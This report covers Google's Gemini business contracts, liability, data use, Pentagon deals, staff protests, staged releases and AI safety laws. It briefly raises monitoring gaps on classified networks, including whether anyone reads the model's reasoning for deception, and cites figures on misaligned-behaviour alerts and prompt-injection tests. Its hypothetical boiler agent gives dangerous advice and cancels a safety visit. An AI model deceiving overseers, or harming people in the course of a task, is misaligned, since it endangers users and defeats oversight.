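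The cloud contract also bars customers from using Google's generative AI in services that people under 18 are likely to use. Google offers Gemini to teenagers with extra protections, so it evidently considers some such use acceptable. It may doubt that thousands of businesses would build equally good protections, or it may not want to be liable if they fail.

Other restrictions protect Google's business. Customers may not use Gemini's output to create similar models, or use Gemini to develop a competing product. Google can suspend a customer immediately if it suspects either. If a customer breaches the acceptable use policy, Google normally allows 24 hours to fix the problem before suspending them, though it can act sooner to protect its systems or other customers.

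### Who pays when something goes wrong

Google's main legal protection for business customers covers copyright and other intellectual property claims. If someone sues a customer claiming that Gemini's output infringes their rights, Google will defend the customer and cover the liability. It makes the same promise for claims about the data it used to train Gemini.

The promise about outputs applies only if the customer is paying for the service and has not altered the output. The customer loses the protection if it should have known that the output was likely to infringe, or if it disabled Google's tools for preventing infringement. Google Cloud's list of covered services includes Gemini Enterprise and generally available Gemini models, so the promise does not cover previews.

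Google gives much less protection against a wrong or harmful answer. It warns customers that output may be inaccurate or offensive. Its total liability for damages is normally limited to what the customer paid for the cloud services in the previous 12 months, and Google isn't liable for lost profits. The same limit generally applies to the customer's liability, but it doesn't apply to either side's promise to defend the other against claims by outsiders.

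That exception matters because Google's contract treats the model's output as the customer's data, and the customer must defend Google against claims that arise from the customer's data or applications. Outside intellectual property, a lawsuit over a harmful answer is therefore mostly the customer's responsibility, even if it names Google.

Customers take on still more responsibility when they use agents. Under a clause that Google Cloud added in April 2025, the customer is solely responsible for what an agent does, for the systems it can reach and for supervising it. Google also states that an agent's actions are not output, so they fall outside its promise to defend customers over infringing output. According to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, in October 2026 Google extended its general usage bans, and the customer's duty to defend Google when someone breaks them, to cover agents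 explicitly.

### A customer-service agent that causes harm

Suppose a company that installs gas boilers builds a customer-service agent on Gemini. The agent can read product manuals and book or cancel engineers' visits. A customer writes that her new boiler smells of gas. The agent replies that a faint smell is normal at first and cancels the visit she had booked. The boiler is leaking, and the gas explodes and injures her.

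Google DeepMind trained the model, so it was responsible for whether Gemini generally treats a smell of gas as an emergency. It should have tested for dangerous advice before release. The Frontier Safety Framework doesn't apply, because one bad answer about a boiler is far below the level of harm it covers. The lab has no separate contract with the boiler company, so its duties come from Google's policies and from whatever the law requires of model developers.

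Google Cloud had to run the service securely, apply the fixed filters and provide the adjustable ones. Probably none of these measures would have stopped the reply. The fixed filters screen for other kinds of content, and the filter for dangerous content might not flag a calm, friendly sentence about a boiler. Google's abuse monitoring is meant to catch customers who break the rules, and this company was trying to help. Nobody at Google Cloud had the job of checking whether the agent's answers were true.

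The boiler company was responsible for that. It should have instructed the agent to send every report of a gas smell to a person and tell the householder to call the emergency line. It could have withheld the power to cancel safety visits, or required an employee to confirm each cancellation. It also had to test and monitor the agent. Google could argue that the company broke the contract, which bans "high-risk activities". Google gives emergency response as an example of such activities in its rules on using Google Maps data.

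The householder never agreed to the contract, so it doesn't stop her from suing Google. If she sued, the boiler company would have to defend Google, because her claim arises from the company's application. A court might still hold Google responsible under product liability law. The contract would then affect only who paid in the end, and it would help Google only if the boiler company had the money.

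If the boiler company sued Google instead, the cap would apply. A company that had paid Google Cloud $60,000 in the previous year could normally recover no more than that, even if the explosion had cost it several million. But if the agent had merely copied pages from another manufacturer's manual into its reply, Google might have to defend the boiler company.

Much of this division is sensible. The boiler company knows about gas, chose the agent's powers and could easily have prevented the accident, while Google can't check every application its customers build. But making the customer "solely responsible" goes too far when the fault is in the model. The boiler company can't inspect Gemini's training, and a later version might fail on a question that an earlier one answered correctly. Google is better placed to find such a fault, but the contract gives it little financial reason to look,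 so most of its incentive has to come from its reputation and the prospect of losing customers.

### What Google gives up by not training on customers' data

Google promises not to train models on business customers' data. Without that promise, a model might learn from a bank's prompts and later repeat something confidential to someone else, and a manufacturer might fear that its methods would improve a service its competitors use. Few large companies would then send Google their internal documents.

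This limits what the lab learns about how its models fail at work. If Gemini keeps misreading a certain kind of invoice, thousands of examples may pass through Google's computers without reaching anyone who could use them for post-training. Businesses also use agents in ways that consumers rarely do, such as moving money between accounts, so what the lab learns from the Gemini app can't fully make up for the loss.

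The contract does leave Google some ways to learn from its customers. A customer can give Google permission to train on its data. If it sends feedback about the service, Google can use that without restriction. An engineer at the bank could therefore help the lab fix the invoice problem by reporting it in general terms. A company that tunes Gemini with its own examples helps only itself, because Google promises that no other customer will have access to the result.

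As with the Gemini app, Google is more likely to learn of failures through these routes when people notice and report them. If an agent is slightly too lenient with loan applicants, the problem may go unnoticed for months. The customer's logs may contain evidence of it, but Google has no general right to read them.

Google can learn more about misuse than about ordinary failure, because it may review flagged prompts from customers on the standard terms to check whether those customers broke the rules. It can't train Gemini on those prompts, even to teach it to refuse the same request. Its staff could presumably write similar prompts themselves, which would be slower but wouldn't expose what a customer had typed.

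Google may still store data that it promises not to train on. By default, it stores Gemini's inputs and outputs for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests. It keeps some search queries for up to three days when a customer connects Gemini to Google Search, and prompts and answers for 30 days when a customer connects Gemini to Google Maps. One of the platform's APIs also saves conversations unless the developer turns this off.

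Customers can avoid most of this storage by changing settings or choosing other features. A company that can't have any data stored on Google's systems therefore has to check each feature it uses.

The promise probably helps Google more than it hurts. The lab still gets plenty of feedback from the Gemini app, and without the promise it would have fewer business customers to learn from. The exemption from abuse logging is harder to defend, because Google could keep its promise on training and still examine suspicious prompts from every customer, as it already does for those who accept the standard terms.

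### Selling Claude and GPT alongside Gemini

Google Cloud offers more than 200 models from Google and its partners, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which also buys computing on Google's chips. Google Cloud therefore earns money from some customers who decide that Gemini isn't the best model for them.

Contract terms vary by model. Anthropic's terms govern the use of Claude on Google Cloud. Google disclaims all liability for models that come with separate terms, and its promise to defend customers against copyright claims doesn't cover those models. If the boiler company had built its agent on Claude, any such protection would have had to come from Anthropic.

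Google still does some of the safety work. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier that checks images sent to Claude for child sexual abuse material and runs separately from the filters Anthropic supplies with the model. Google Cloud says prompt logging for partners' models is off by default, though the stricter rules for designated models override this.

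Google DeepMind wants businesses to choose Gemini. Google Cloud does too, but it would rather sell Claude than lose a customer to Amazon or Microsoft. Selling competitors' models puts useful pressure on Google DeepMind, because Google Cloud customers can compare Gemini with those models and switch. It also gives Google access to rivals' traffic, which could be commercially valuable. Google says it uses the logs for designated models only to monitor abuse.

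Pichai has argued that customers buy a whole solution from Google Cloud, not just a model. The contract partly supports this claim. A bank that already uses Google for data storage, security controls and support has good reason to get its model there too, and Google's copyright promise makes Gemini more attractive than a model without one. Tuning a Gemini model ties the customer more closely to Google, because Google owns the rights in the tuned model and the customer can export it only where the service allows.

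Google Cloud also offers its rivals' models, which suggests that many customers care a great deal about which model they get, and not only about the whole solution. The rest of the package may decide which cloud a company uses, while its engineers still choose a model for each task. In Europe, Google has to help customers move their data to another provider and is not allowed to charge them for switching.

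### Whether other clouds sell Gemini

Google has been less willing to let other clouds sell Gemini. Amazon and Microsoft, its two largest competitors in cloud computing, both sell models from several developers, but neither had Gemini in its main catalogue in 2025. Oracle was an exception, announcing in August 2025 that it would offer Gemini to its cloud customers through a connection to Vertex AI.

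Gemini was therefore largely, though never completely, absent from rival clouds in 2025. This is less certain for December 2026, because these arrangements can change quickly.

Google offers Gemini mostly on its own cloud, which gives businesses a reason to become Google Cloud customers. This also simplifies safety, since Google can run the filters, watch for abuse and withdraw a faulty model without depending on a competitor. Anthropic instead offers Claude through other companies' clouds, including Google's. This lets it reach more customers, but it has to rely partly on Google to police how they use Claude.

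## Government and military customers

The lab's Launch Review forum approves models but not their customers, and a new customer doesn't by itself trigger another assessment. Google Cloud can therefore sign a contract months after the review that sets who uses Gemini, for what purposes and with which filters.

The most important case is the US Department of Defense, which President Trump has renamed the Department of War. It buys from Google Public Sector, the part of Google Cloud that serves US government bodies.

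### The rules up to 2024

Google reportedly bought DeepMind in 2014 on condition that its AI would never serve military or weapons purposes. Turner, a research scientist who resigned from the lab over a Pentagon deal in 2026, calls this an explicit promise in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). The terms of the sale are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the condition was legally binding or had an end date. The lab never got the separate legal structure that might have helped it enforce such a condition.

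Google's own written limits came out of an employee protest. In 2018 it was working on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work and Google let the contract expire, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. Google then published its AI Principles, which listed "Applications we will not pursue". These included weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to ..." and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". According to Turner, the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract that year.

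The list always allowed some military business, since general cloud computing is not a weapon. Google won a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud programme in December 2022, while the pledge was still in force.

In 2018, Hassabis, DeepMind's other founders, Dean and the lab also signed an outside pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack people without human control. Google can rewrite its own principles but not this pledge, although nobody can enforce it.

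By 2024 some of the lab's staff thought Google's cloud contracts were undermining these commitments. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reported that about 200 employees, 5 per cent of the lab, urged the company in a letter dated 16 May to drop its military contracts. They also wanted Google to review how military clients used the lab's technology and to set up a new governance body. Google had taken no decisive action when the letter became public that August, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*.

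### What changed in February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the exclusions on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" as a reason, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. The current principles call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, according to a BBC report cited in 王 (2026), *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*. According to Turner, Google's test for a project is whether "the benefits substantially outweigh the harms".

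According to Turner, Hassabis has since told staff that "nothing's changed about our principles". He may mean that Google's values are the same and only the way of applying them is new, but that is a large change in practice. Under the old text, an engineer could object to a project by showing that it belonged to a forbidden category. Now the engineer has to win an argument about the size of the benefits and harms, usually with less information than the people who want the sale.

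### The contracts of 2025 and 2026

*Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) announced a deal worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon's AI office on 14 July 2025. The deal let the Pentagon use Google's frontier AI, its TPUs and Agentspace, a Google product for workplace agents. Kelly, a vice president at Google Public Sector, added that a version of Google's cloud designed to run disconnected from outside networks was already authorised for secret and top secret data. Google therefore had the technical means to support classified work before it agreed to let Gemini be used for it.

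Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed similar contracts that month. After a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of paperwork, much of it heavily redacted. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". All four agreements provided for a two-way exchange of information, which makes them closer to joint development than to an ordinary cloud sale.

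In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its personnel a Gemini chatbot. In March 2026 Google added Gemini agents for the Pentagon's workforce of three million. Both were for unclassified work. In late April the Pentagon said it was adding Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash to the portal (Salcedo, 2026, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*).

Google signed an agreement on 27 April 2026 allowing its AI to be used in classified military work, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had amended its existing contract and said the change included API access. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements covering classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind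 Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Google has not published the amendment. The wording comes from The Information, whose report Reuters could not verify, according to The Jerusalem Post. Under the reported wording, the Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The two sides agree that Gemini is not meant for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google gets no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

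| | AI Principles, 2018 | AI Principles since February 2025 | Classified amendment, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Excluded if their main purpose is to injure people | No named exclusion | Autonomous weapons "should not" lack appropriate human oversight |
| Surveillance | Excluded if it violates international norms | No named exclusion | Domestic mass surveillance "should not" happen |
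| Who judges a particular use | Google | Google | The US government, if the use is lawful |

The phrase about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If so, domestic mass surveillance would be consistent with the amendment as long as people supervised it.

Legal experts doubt that the limits bind the Pentagon. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against mass domestic surveillance but Google's did not. He cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so other clauses might weaken that guarantee. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google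 and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and told the military and defence contractors to stop using its products, after the company refused to accept "all lawful" use. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Google, which has many other government contracts, could expect similar treatment if it also refused.

### What the model review could not cover

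Google approves a model partly on the basis of safeguards, such as monitoring, that operate only after release. Classified military networks are not connected to the public internet. According to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, employees who opposed the deal argued that this would prevent Google from seeing what the Pentagon asked Gemini or what the Pentagon did with the answers.

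Turner adds that perhaps nobody with suitable training is reading the model's written reasoning for signs of deception. He thinks Google probably supplies servers that run Gemini inside the military's data centre, which would make "API access" a misleading description. This is a guess, though it fits what is known about such networks.

The objectors are mainly concerned about what the Pentagon itself might order its people to do. Google might answer that the Pentagon vets those people, as Google vets its own, but background checks protect against a rogue user, not against the institution's orders.

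Under the framework, any material change in a model's risk assessment goes back to the governance function that approved the release. Loosening the filters for a military customer could well be such a change. Google has not said whether anyone at the lab reassessed Gemini before the April signing.

### Staff objections and management's replies

On the day of the signing, employees published a letter asking Pichai to reject all classified work, because they saw no other way to guarantee that Google's AI would not contribute to serious harm. More than 600 employees from Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions signed it, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). An anonymous researcher at the lab told Nolan a week later that the total had reached about a thousand.

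That is far fewer than in 2018, but the numbers are hard to compare. The same researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the deal, because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating one. A former employee who resigned over Maven said Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to organise.

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, was the main defender of its Pentagon AI deal. He argued in a memo to staff that working with governments, including on national security, would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026). *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reported that he did not directly confirm that the contract existed. Google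 said publicly that it was proud to be part of "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

Several people resigned, including René Mayrhofer, a director working on Android security, who said that management had "lost its moral compass". In October, two of the lab's researchers, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, told the BBC why they had left. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori had joined to work on electricity grids and also objected to Project Nimbus, a Google contract with Israel. Google told the BBC that it reviews public sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its acceptable use policy and AI Principles. It said staff can raise concerns safely and that it forbids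 retaliation.

Other staff in Britain have turned to unions. On 5 May they asked Google DeepMind to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite, hoping to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Talks with managers failed, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to trigger a ballot covering about 1,000 staff. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes a union official who complained that managers treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". The lab's spokesperson said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

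The vote had not yet taken place on 1 December, when *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) put the number of staff covered at 1,200. The organisers want staff to have the right to refuse particular projects on ethical grounds. Such a right could slow a project that needs specialists, but it would do little to prevent the sale of a model they had already finished.

### Do company principles settle every sale?

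If Google's principles apply equally to the lab and the cloud business, it should make little difference which of them signs a contract. Google's reply to the BBC supports this view, and there is one good example of a review changing a decision. Google had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology for directing drone swarms by voice, but on 11 February 2026 it told the government that it was withdrawing. It gave a lack of resources as the official reason, but The Next Web reported that records seen by Bloomberg showed the decision followed an internal ethics review.

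Reviewers could judge the drone contest by its purpose, but a contract for any lawful purpose doesn't specify one, and Google won't learn later which purposes the Pentagon chose. The same principles can therefore bar Google from building a weapon but allow it to sell a general-purpose model that helps someone else select targets. The anonymous researcher told Nolan that Gemini is too large and slow to run on a drone, but he feared that the April terms would set a precedent for more capable systems.

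Standard products may get even less attention. Turner began his campaign over cloud services for US immigration enforcement, and he says Google replied that the agents were merely using commercially available services. That defence would apply to almost anything in Google Cloud's catalogue, including Gemini.

### How much say the lab still has

Turner's account is the most detailed evidence that the lab has lost influence over how customers use its models. In February 2026 Dean suggested that Turner write to Pichai, Hassabis and Kurian, and none of them replied. Turner then collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean and drafted a 25-page proposal for a review body under Google's chief scientist. The cloud business would have held two of the body's seven seats, and reviews could have delayed a contract by no more than ten days. Executives could have overruled the body, but a yearly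 report to AI staff would have disclosed when they did.

On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner says he never received an assessment. Google signed less than four weeks later, although senior managers had assured him that it wouldn't.

Turner left in protest, so he is not neutral, but he gives dates and includes evidence that favours Google, such as the drone withdrawal. He infers from the lack of binding limits in the amendment that Dean and Hassabis can't have pushed hard. This is his weakest inference, because in January the Pentagon had given AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use", and even a determined executive may have had to choose between those terms and no deal.

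His account also shows that the lab's leaders were involved. Hassabis helped to remove the weapons pledge, and Turner says Hassabis was "at the table" for every contract in the essay. Hassabis preferred personal influence to formal rules, and doubted that a governance board would choose well "when it came to the crunch". The lab's researchers had relied on written promises, so they have lost more than its leaders. But influence that depends on one person is fragile, and Hassabis stopped running the lab in August.

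Researchers can still affect a deal indirectly. In March, Dean and other Google staff signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that the brief made some Pentagon officials more reluctant to rely on Google.

### Who can refuse a customer

No public document names a person or body at Google DeepMind with the right to veto a sale by Google Cloud. The drone case shows that someone at Google can stop a project after an ethics review, but not who conducted the review or made the final decision. The public record on the April amendment identifies the unit that handles government business and the executive who defended the deal to staff, but not who approved it.

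Pichai presumably could have refused, since both Kurian and the head of the lab answer to him. The staff letter and Turner's plan both depended on persuading him. Now that Google has signed, it can't veto a lawful operation and may never hear of one. It could still decline to renew the contract, as it did with Maven, but it has not published how long the April amendment lasts.

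## Release stages, published safety reports and legal duties

Google often gives a new Gemini model to a few customers before everyone else. Until recently it could decide when to publish the results of its safety tests, and in 2025 it published some of them late enough to cause a public dispute. European and Californian laws now set some of the deadlines, and a New York law will add more from 1 January 2027.

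### The four stages of a release

| Stage | Who gets the model | Unit that gives access | Safety documents so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted testers | People or organisations Google has chosen | Google DeepMind, often with Google Cloud | No consistent practice |
| Experimental | Members of the public who accept an unfinished model | Mainly Google DeepMind, through AI Studio and the Gemini app | None at first for Gemini 2.5 Pro; no model card for Gemini 2.0 Pro |
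| Preview | Developers and businesses | Google DeepMind through AI Studio; Google Cloud through the Agent Platform | Model card; also a full report for Gemini 3 Pro |
| General availability | All eligible customers | Every unit that offers the model | Model card; a fuller report for some models |

A model can skip stages. Trusted testers may be looking for faults, or may be organisations that Google wants to help before attackers get a similar model. The Frontier Safety Framework lets Google skip the full capability assessment for some low-risk releases to these testers.

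An experimental release is much more open. Google used this label for models it still expected to change, and Gemini 2.0 Pro never moved past this stage. Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, has no card for 2.0 Pro and describes it in a footnote as an experimental model only, although paying subscribers to the Gemini app could use it.

A preview lets developers build on a model before Google commits to keeping it stable. AI Studio and Google Cloud offer previews under different contracts, but one model card covers both. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* model card (2026) refers AI Studio developers to the API terms and Agent Platform customers to Google Cloud's terms.

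The general availability label is mainly commercial. It means that businesses get Google Cloud's full contractual commitments. Release labels mean little to the public. Someone who picks a model in the Gemini app may be using one that is still in preview for developers.

Google must test a new model before its first external deployment, whatever its release label. The framework has no general requirement that Google publish the results. Google aims to warn governments about severe unmitigated dangers, but otherwise says only that it "may also consider" telling other organisations. Model cards and safety reports are a separate practice, which Google could change freely until lawmakers intervened.

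### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an experimental model for developers and paying subscribers. A few days later it made the model free for everyone in the Gemini app. It published no safety document with either release.

Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics thought this broke promises Google had made to the US government in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. In the 2023 promises, Google and other companies agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for all significant new models they released to the public.

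The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. By then Google was also offering the model as a preview. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google put off the detailed technical report until the 2.5 series was generally available and promised regular reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". By 9 May, Google had removed that promise from the card, though it may have decided to report the results in another form.

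A Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company planned to publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, a specialist in AI governance, said this might leave out versions that Google had tuned for work such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. His concern is more pressing now that Google sells a Cyber Permissive version of Gemini 4 Argon.

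Google made 2.5 Pro generally available in June and published the technical report then, 12 weeks after the first release.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter organised by PauseAI, a campaign group. They accused Google of breaking the commitments it made at the 2024 summit in Seoul, and asked it to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. It defended the delay by saying that the early releases were experimental and that fuller documents would follow when the model was generally available.

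The lawmakers had the better case, because anyone with a Google account could use the model, whatever its label. Google's argument for waiting was reasonable, since a detailed report on a model that is still changing can soon be out of date, and an early release helps the company find faults. But Google could have avoided this problem by publishing a short report on the version people were already using and updating it later.

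Although the documents were late, Google could have finished its tests before March and been slow to write them up. Outsiders couldn't check this until the documents appeared.

### What Google published for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

| Model | First customers | Wide release | Model card | Fuller safety report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Within days, as an experimental model | 16 April 2025 | June 2025 |
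| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Same day | 18 November 2025 | November 2025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Same day | 19 February 2026 | Summary in the card only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | 10 November 2026 | Not listed in early November | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | Same day | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
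| Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Live | By early December 2026 | Varied by product | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Google published its documentation much faster for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives the same month for its own publication and the model's release, and the lab's list dates the card to launch day. The card also contains more about the Gemini 3 family than earlier cards did about their model families. Google's separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) appeared the same month. Developers got Gemini 3 Pro as a preview, so Google did not need to wait for general availability before publishing.

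Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, complained that the safety documents did not name the outside testers, so nobody could ask them to confirm Google's account. Google's launch announcement named several of them, which partly answers the complaint, but readers still couldn't match each finding to the organisation that made it.

Full reports remained rare after that. On a safety page updated after April 2026, Google DeepMind listed one only for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had released several Gemini models in between, including 3.1 Pro, but covered them with model cards.

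The Argon report was much more detailed. It is more than 90 pages long and has sections on training, filters, monitoring after launch and how well the safeguards withstand jailbreaks. Google published it in the month of Argon's general release. The card and Dragan and Popa's shorter account are both dated 13 October.

A small group of cybersecurity partners could use Argon from 30 September, as Mills reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026). The lab's list dates each card by when Google published or last updated it, so an earlier version of the Argon card could have existed. If it did not, the first users had the model for almost two weeks before the public could read about its safety.

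The dates of any safety documents for Neon, Hydrogen and Live are unconfirmed. The latest Gemini entry in the lab's list is from 5 November, before Google announced Neon or Live, so the absence of those two from the list is not evidence that Google published late.

### Gemini 4 Carbon's limited release

Carbon is a better test, because customers were already using it on 5 November. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 28 October as Google's strongest, especially in cybersecurity and long tasks. At first, only selected cybersecurity defenders could use it. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Google would open it to others "as soon as possible" after gathering feedback and improving its safeguards.

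The defenders got access through the Fairwind Program, whose members are Google Cloud customers, government agencies and security companies, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. The lab presents the programme as its own, but organisations that want to join must ask their Google Cloud account team. Google therefore divides responsibility for even its most restricted releases between the lab and Google Cloud.

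Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the conditions for access to the model. Google checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. The organisation may give access only to its own teams for cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing (breaking into a system with permission to find its weaknesses). It must track which employees use the model and may not share or resell access.

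These conditions are stricter than those ordinary customers face, and they reduce the risk of misuse. Google counts them as a safeguard, since it described Fairwind in the Argon report's chapter on safety and security measures. But staff at a hospital or telecommunications company who use the model for real work on important systems need to know how it fails as much as any later customer does. Google can give them this information privately, but that doesn't help outside researchers.

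Google published some safety results with the announcement. In *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, Constantin (2026) reported that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon in Google's tests. Severe alerts about misaligned behaviour in Google's internal coding work fell by almost 80 per cent, and none of the prompt injections in one outside benchmark succeeded. Franzen, however, reported that Carbon invented facts more often than Argon on a test of factual knowledge. These results can all be right because the tests measure different things.

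None of those figures shows whether Carbon reached a critical capability level. The closest evidence comes from cybersecurity tests that Google ran without the model's guardrails, in which Carbon scored 88.2 per cent on finding real vulnerabilities and 54.8 per cent on exploiting them. A model with those abilities needs a careful assessment against the cyber threshold, which the scores alone don't provide.

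It is unclear whether Google completed that assessment before 28 October or relied on the exemption for trusted testers. The exemption would only have delayed the full assessment, because a wider release is not low-risk in the same way. The US government may also have seen more than the public, since TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a product listing based on Google's announcement, reports that Google was taking part in the government's voluntary pre-release testing.

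On 10 November, Google opened Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* that consumers needed a subscription, which cost at least $100 a month in the United States. To use Carbon in Search, they also had to be 18 or older and have a personal Google account.

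Argon and Carbon both reached the wider public 13 days after the defenders received them. When Google held Argon back, AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) attributed the decision to safety. The matching intervals may be a coincidence, but a fixed schedule would also produce them, and it would make it harder for the defenders' feedback to delay a launch.

### How the laws treat Google's three roles

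The three laws assign duties by role, and Google has several of those roles at once. None of the laws has separate rules for a lab, a product team and a cloud seller within one company.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is the company that develops it and puts it on the European market under its own name. Google is therefore the provider of Gemini, whichever unit supplies it. When Google builds the model into Search or the Gemini app, it is also the provider of an AI system and has further duties, such as making clear to people that they are dealing with AI. Google must also give businesses that build their own products on Gemini the technical information about the model that they need to meet their own duties.

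The American laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are narrower and apply to the developer that trained a frontier model. Google has no extra duties under them for selling Gemini through Google Cloud, and selling Claude there doesn't make Google responsible for Anthropic's reports.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
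| Strictest rules apply to | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations in training | Models above 10²⁶ calculations, from developers with revenue over $500 million | Much the same group as in California |
| What counts as release | Supplying a model for use in the EU in the course of business, free or paid | Making a model available to a third party, unless mainly to develop or evaluate it | Largely as in California |
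| What Google must publish | A summary of the training data; in some cases, summaries of its safety framework and model report | Its safety framework, and a transparency report by the day of deployment | Its safety framework, and release information similar to California's |
| Deadline for incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
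| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

Google doesn't publish how much computing it uses to train Gemini, but its flagship models are almost certainly above both thresholds.

The EU's AI Act sets out general duties, and a voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet them. Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign the code, but warned that Europe's rules might slow the development of AI there. Under the code, Google has to give the AI Office a detailed safety report on a new model before putting it on the market, though it can sometimes finish the report slightly later. The public doesn't get this report, and Google has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can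 remove commercial secrets from the summary.

The code also requires a company to define who is responsible for these risks at every level, including who owns each risk and who provides independent assurance. The governance paragraph in version 3.1 of Google's framework uses very similar language. The AI Office can ask for the details that Google left out of the public version.

If even one Fairwind member used Carbon in Europe from 28 October, Google had probably put the model on the European market that day. The Act has no general exemption for models with few customers. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but a telecommunications company using Carbon to protect its own network is doing more than testing it for Google.

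California's SB 53 sets the clearest deadline for publication. By the time Google deploys a new frontier model, it must publish the model's intended uses and restrictions, summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and how much outsiders took part in them. A model card can contain all of this. Google may remove material to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and why.

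The important question for Carbon is whether Google gave it to defenders mainly to evaluate it. Google wanted their feedback, which supports that reading. But it presented Fairwind as a way to protect vital infrastructure, which sounds like ordinary use. If Carbon was released for ordinary use, its transparency report was due on 28 October. A week after that date, the lab's list of model cards had no entry for Carbon.

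That doesn't prove Google broke the law. It could have published the information elsewhere, and the required summaries can be short. It might also regard Carbon as a version of Argon too similar to need a new report, although calling it "our next frontier model" makes that argument harder to make. A regulator would need to see Google's reasoning.

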